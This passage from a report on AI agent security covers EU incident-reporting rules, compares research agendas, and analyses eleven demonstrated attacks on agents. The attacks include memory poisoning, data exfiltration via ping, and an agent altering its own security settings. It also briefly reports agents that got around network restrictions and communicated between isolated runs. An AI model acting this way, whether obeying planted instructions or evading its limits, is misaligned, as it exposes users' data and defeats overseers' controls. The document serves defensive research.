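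Suppose the maker of a browser agent becomes reasonably certain at 9am on a Monday that attackers are using a flaw in it to steal email. The maker must send an early warning by 9am on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9am on Thursday. Once a "corrective or mitigating measure" exists, it has 14 days to send a final report. For a severe incident, the final report is instead due within a month of the fuller notification.

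Under this wording, a vendor could finish reporting before it has solved the problem. A filter that blocks the attackers' current text could count as a mitigating measure, so the final report might come due while the agent is still vulnerable to a reworded attack. The reports also go to authorities rather than the public, so other developers may not learn from them as they would from a CVE entry.

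Two limits on the duty matter particularly for agents. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains that a vulnerability is reportable only if there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it without the system owner's permission. The tests in which Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the barrier missing in Atlas would therefore not have been enough to require a report. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026) adds that the Act covers apps and browser extensions that people install, but not necessarily software that runs only on the vendor's servers. An agent in a browser extension is probably covered, while a similar agent used through a website may not be.

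Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that open-source software stewards, such as foundations that support widely used free software, come under the reporting duty on 11 December 2027. The Act's main security requirements take effect the same day. Products will then generally have to be secure by default and reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Regulators will have to decide whether susceptibility to prompt injection, which OpenAI doesn't expect anyone to eliminate fully, counts as such a vulnerability.

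## The research agendas compared

Regulators can't require protections that nobody knows how to build, and some gaps in agent security still have no known solution. Since mid-2025, several groups have published lists of what researchers and developers should work on. The lists overlap a good deal, but most don't rank the problems by priority, and they differ on how much of the protection better-trained models can provide.

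### Who wrote the agendas

The research funder Schmidt Sciences brought industrial and academic researchers together with the policy research organisation RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) draws on their discussions to set out ten security goals and 38 actions. The goals fall under three pillars: protecting agents from outsiders, protecting what users entrust to their agents, and protecting everyone else from agents built to do harm. Each action has one or more labels: open problem, research need, engineering need or communication need. Twelve are labelled only as engineering needs, which suggests that developers could start on them without waiting for further research.

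Users entrust an agent with their goals as well as their data. Suppose Alice asks an agent to compare health insurance plans. If it misses an important fact, it does the job badly but is still pursuing her goal. If someone has set it up to steer every user towards one plan, it betrays her goal, even if she would have chosen that plan anyway.

The other agendas came from smaller or more specialised groups. Christodorescu and 13 co-authors from Google, Meta, universities and security firms began their 2025 report with the standard security architecture and identified four places where agents fit it badly. The 2026 successor, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, involves many of the same institutions and builds on that diagnosis to argue that developers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce security outside it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner drew seven research directions from their browser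 tests. The Frontier Model Forum based its seven open questions on discussions with security experts inside and outside the organisation.

| Agenda | What it puts first | What it largely leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nichols and colleagues | No ranking, though participants repeatedly asked for a shared test platform | Which of the 38 actions matter most |
| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | Separating instructions from data, policies that software can verify, and information-flow control | How to stop models from flattering, deceiving or making things up |
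| Roesner and Kohlbrenner | No ranking | Agents outside the browser |
| Frontier Model Forum | No ranking, though permissions that change with the task come first in its list | Whether developers should hold back a product until a control works |

All four agendas call for permissions that suit the user's task. The Forum points out that withdrawing each permission straight after use would be a nuisance for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. Its other questions concern monitoring that respects privacy, testing against attackers, reliability when nobody is attacking, agents' identities, the use of agents for defence, and human oversight.

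Roesner and Kohlbrenner want browser makers to define exactly what can pass between a web page and an agent, isolate agents by origin, and limit how information and actions move between origins. They also propose reserving some sensitive actions for a real person, inferring what the user wants and would permit, and agreeing on common rules across browsers. Finally, they propose recording the source of everything an agent reads. Suppose Alice visits a fake copy of her bank's website, and the phone number on it stays in her agent's chat history. When she later asks for the bank's number, the agent may give her the fraudster's. This can happen without a planted instruction on the page, so resistance to prompt injection wouldn't help, but a record of which site supplied the number could.

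Government work in 2026 has concentrated on advice and standards. NIST's principles for agent identity, for example, cover a need that Nichols and colleagues and the Forum both list. Multi-agent systems get less attention. Nichols and colleagues propose ways to verify other agents and detect collusion, and the Forum warns that people can't review every output when many agents work in parallel, but neither focuses mainly on these systems.

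The agendas also contain little about why companies release agents early. Nichols and colleagues come closest, writing that competition gives developers of agent protocols little incentive to put security first. They also leave for later meetings the useful question of which security-critical tasks are unlikely to become commercial products.

### Eleven attacks and five principles

Both the 2025 report and its successor examine 11 attacks that security researchers demonstrated, mostly on commercial agents. The attacks include stealing ChatGPT conversations through planted memories and using ping to take secrets from Claude Code's users. For each attack, the successor lists which of five security principles the agent's design broke. The principles are least privilege, complete mediation, secure information flow, tamper resistance and what the paper calls the "human weak link". Tamper resistance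 means that attackers cannot alter the trusted parts of the system. The "human weak link" principle requires designers to allow for people who misread prompts, choose bad settings or write bugs.

| Principle | Attacks according to the summary table | Attacks according to the case descriptions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 | OpenAI's Operator agent copied personal details from one website to an attacker's page |
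| Least privilege | 6 | 7 | The coding agent Devin could make any of its network ports public |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 | A command-line tool passed harmful control codes to the user's terminal |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | 3 | The coding agent Amp changed its own security settings |
| Human weak link | 2 | 1 | A web page persuaded an agent to copy a command and run it |

The two counts differ because the paper's summary table doesn't match its case descriptions for three of the attacks. On either count, every attack broke secure information flow. The paper infers that developers could have prevented these attacks by applying the principles.

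The sample is a weak basis for general conclusions. Ten of the 11 cases come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, an author of the 2025 report. He looks for ways to make agents leak data or run commands, so his cases can't show how common each kind of failure is. The analysis also has no comparison group of agents that followed the principles and withstood similar attacks.

The result for secure information flow is less striking than it looks, because the paper uses the principle in two ways. In the Operator case, the principle was broken when private data reached an attacker. In the case of Devin's ports, the paper says the agent broke it by accepting instructions from an unknown source. If accepting such instructions is enough, every successful prompt injection breaks the principle by definition.

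Fairly ordinary measures would still have blocked the routes used in several attacks. Sourcegraph could have prevented its agent, Amp, from editing its own settings file. The command-line tool could have removed the control codes before they reached the terminal. Limits on outgoing traffic would have closed the ping route in Claude Code and could have stopped Devin from sending secrets to an attacker's server.

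Other cases need mechanisms that don't exist yet. Operator had permission to browse, and moving from a GitHub page to a site where the user is logged in can be a normal part of a task. To stop the theft, a monitor would have had to detect that the user didn't want that visit, or track the personal details from one page to the next. The paper calls building such a mechanism for language models an open problem. It also says a fixed list of safe ports for Devin might not suit every task.

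The cases therefore support using old principles to block particular attack routes, but they don't show that an attacker would have failed to find another. In a stronger test, outsiders would choose the attacks, run them on the same agent with and without the controls, and be free to adapt them. CELLMATE's 12 scripted attacks are a small step in this direction, but the people who built the system also wrote the attacks. One of them, Earlence Fernandes, also co-wrote the 2025 report.

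### How much should depend on the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes making models more robust as the dominant approach in the field. That may be true of companies, since Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that most makers of browser agents seemed to focus on preventing prompt injection. It is less clear for research. Ling and colleagues surveyed 247 papers and found that the most developed of the recurring defences were access control, policy enforcement and information-flow control, all of which limit what a deceived model can do.

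The best evidence for relying on models is how much they have improved. Trajectory Labs' attacks rarely worked on Anthropic's latest models, even with no permission checks, and a better model stopped most of the attacks on OpenClaw. Some decisions, such as which medical details a caterer needs, depend on a model's judgement, and *Capable but Careless* found large differences between models. Limits set outside the model can also make agents slower or less useful, as CaMeL and IsolateGPT showed.

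The main argument for treating the model as untrusted is that attackers adapt. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested, including several that had looked strong against fixed attacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that attackers can develop separate attacks on a model and on the second model guarding it, then combine them to get past both. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, reports more general reasons for doubt from speakers at a November 2025 seminar in Germany. Eric Wong of the University of Pennsylvania presented a theoretical result that attackers can always break rule-following in models that use attention, the mechanism current language models use to relate words to one another. Giovanni Cherubin of Microsoft argued that every existing defence against prompt injection has inherent limitations.

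Even the 0.09% success rate in Trajectory Labs' tests may be too high. If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 3,000 emails would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9991^3,000). Real attempts are not independent, so the true risk could be much lower or higher. If skilled attackers with plenty of time and computing power still failed against the newest models, relying on the model would be much more reasonable, at least for tasks where a failure does little harm.

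In practice, both sides want to combine the two kinds of defence. The Forum recommends fixed limits outside the agent's reasoning, along with classifiers that make attacks less likely to succeed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests letting models interpret requests and plan while separate software enforces the limits. Christodorescu and colleagues cite SkillFence, an earlier system that corrects a voice assistant's misunderstandings with outside information from the user's browsing history and installed apps. The two sides still disagree about which protections should still hold when the model fails.

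Multiplying the failure rates of combined defences can overstate the protection they give. Suppose a model obeys 1% of planted instructions, and a policy forbids 19 of the 20 harmful actions an attacker might want. Multiplying 1% by one-twentieth gives a success rate of 0.05% per attempt, or about 14% over 300 attempts. But an attacker who knows the policy will choose the permitted action, which raises the chance of success over 300 attempts to 95%, the same as with no policy. The policy is still very useful if the 19 forbidden actions include the most harmful ones.

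### Where research effort has gone

The survey by Ling and colleagues includes three papers from 2023, 42 from 2024, 121 from 2025, and 81 from the first four months of 2026. Almost as many papers are mainly about defences (64) as about attacks (66), but there are gaps in which threats researchers study and what they measure.

| What the papers cover | Number of papers | Share of the 247 |
|---|---|---|
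| Prompt injection | 142 | 57% |
| Memory poisoning | 24 | 10% |
| Failures of coordination between agents | 14 | 6% |
| Web browsing | 93 | 38% |
| Healthcare | 28 | 11% |
| Attack success rate as a measure | 129 | 52% |
| Usefulness as a measure | 22 | 9% |
| Delay as a measure | 8 | 3% |
| Financial cost as a measure | 7 | 3% |

The last four rows make it hard to judge whether a defence is ready for a product. A company choosing between two defences needs to know how often each blocks legitimate work, how much it slows the agent down and what it costs to run.

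As Ling and colleagues warn, these counts measure attention, and a topic with few papers isn't necessarily neglected. Prompt injection deserves a lot of work because so many attacks begin with it, but memory and coordination between agents look understudied given what has already gone wrong. Attackers could use ChatGPT's memory to keep stealing conversations. In the OpenAI incident where agents got around network restrictions, they also used a shared package service to communicate between runs that were supposed to be isolated. Checking each agent separately might not reveal that kind of cooperation. Interest in multi-agent systems has grown since 2024. They were the subject of 10% of the survey's papers that year, 24% in 2025 and 17% in early 2026.

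One weakness of the survey is that more than two-thirds of its papers were preprints, which may change before publication. The researchers also used GPT-5.4 to suggest papers, which could favour well-known topics, although people checked every suggestion. They did not record each person's classifications separately, so they could not report how often people agreed.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It reviewed 116 papers and found that defences were concentrated on the parts of agents where researchers had already studied attacks. One person classified the papers, and most of the analysis extends only to April 2025. The two surveys probably cover many of the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies.

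Researchers often leave limits out of agents built for security work too. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on such agents and found that in 95% of them, the agent could operate fully autonomously. Only 13% included guardrails, and 13% had a person review the work at any point. Five per cent measured whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope. Many of these agents are presumably research prototypes with no real users, but they give companies few examples of capable agents with firm limits.

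Ling and colleagues want future systems to record where each stored memory came from and when to stop trusting it, and to control permissions more finely. They also call for longer tests that include memory and cooperation between agents. Another proposal is an assurance case, a documented argument that an agent is safe enough for a particular use. A hospital, for example, would set out the likely threats, the records the agent could reach, the controls in place, the test results, and what staff would do if something went wrong. The hospital would learn more from this than from a score on a general benchmark.

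### What the agendas have produced

Some proposals exist only in research systems, while others have partly reached products. CaMeL, FIDES and IsolateGPT appeared before any of the agendas, so the table doesn't show that the agendas caused this work.

| Proposal | Research so far | Products and standards so far |
|---|---|---|
| Separate instructions from data inside the model | Trained defences that adaptive attackers usually beat | Models that rank instructions by source, with no guarantee |
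| Fit permissions to the task | Conseca, Progent, AC4A and CELLMATE | Chrome's limits on relevant sites, only partly in place in December 2025 |
| Track and restrict the flow of data | CaMeL and FIDES | No product named in the agendas |
| Isolate agents by app or website | IsolateGPT | Firefox's assistant, which cannot see other sites' frames or act on pages |
| Ask people only about important actions | Janus, for comparing designs | Claude Code's auto mode |
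| Give each agent its own identity | NIST's draft project | Separate accounts for agents in Windows, and NIST's ten principles |
| List an agent's components | A draft format | No common standard |

The survey of 116 papers comes with a draft format for listing components and a program that checks whether a list is valid. Nichols and colleagues had labelled such a format an engineering need, along with a way to identify versions of an agent, which the list depends on.

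Progress has been slowest on tracking data and separating it from instructions, where the main difficulty is scientific. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three ways to stop security labels from spreading to everything an agent writes. A system could estimate how much an output reveals about each input. It could remove or change one input and see whether the agent's action changes. Or researchers could trace each input's influence through the model's internal calculations. These are research directions, and a product would also need to run these checks quickly and withstand attackers who try to hide an input's influence.

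The shared test platform that workshop participants strongly requested in 2025 has not arrived either. Researchers have many benchmarks, but AgentDojo, the most widely reused, appears in only 30 of the 247 papers. A year after the workshop, the Forum still listed standard tests for security and reliability among its open questions. Nichols and colleagues wanted realistic copies of company networks, servers, phones and power grids. These are expensive to build and hard for outsiders to obtain, and a company that paid for one would also help its competitors.

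Some delays have causes other than a lack of research. In June 2025, Nichols and colleagues wrote that known techniques were enough to protect logs from an agent that tries to rewrite them. The software around the model should write the log and store it where the agent can't change it. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, published in 2026, attacks on logs and audits still worked against three of the four agents tested.
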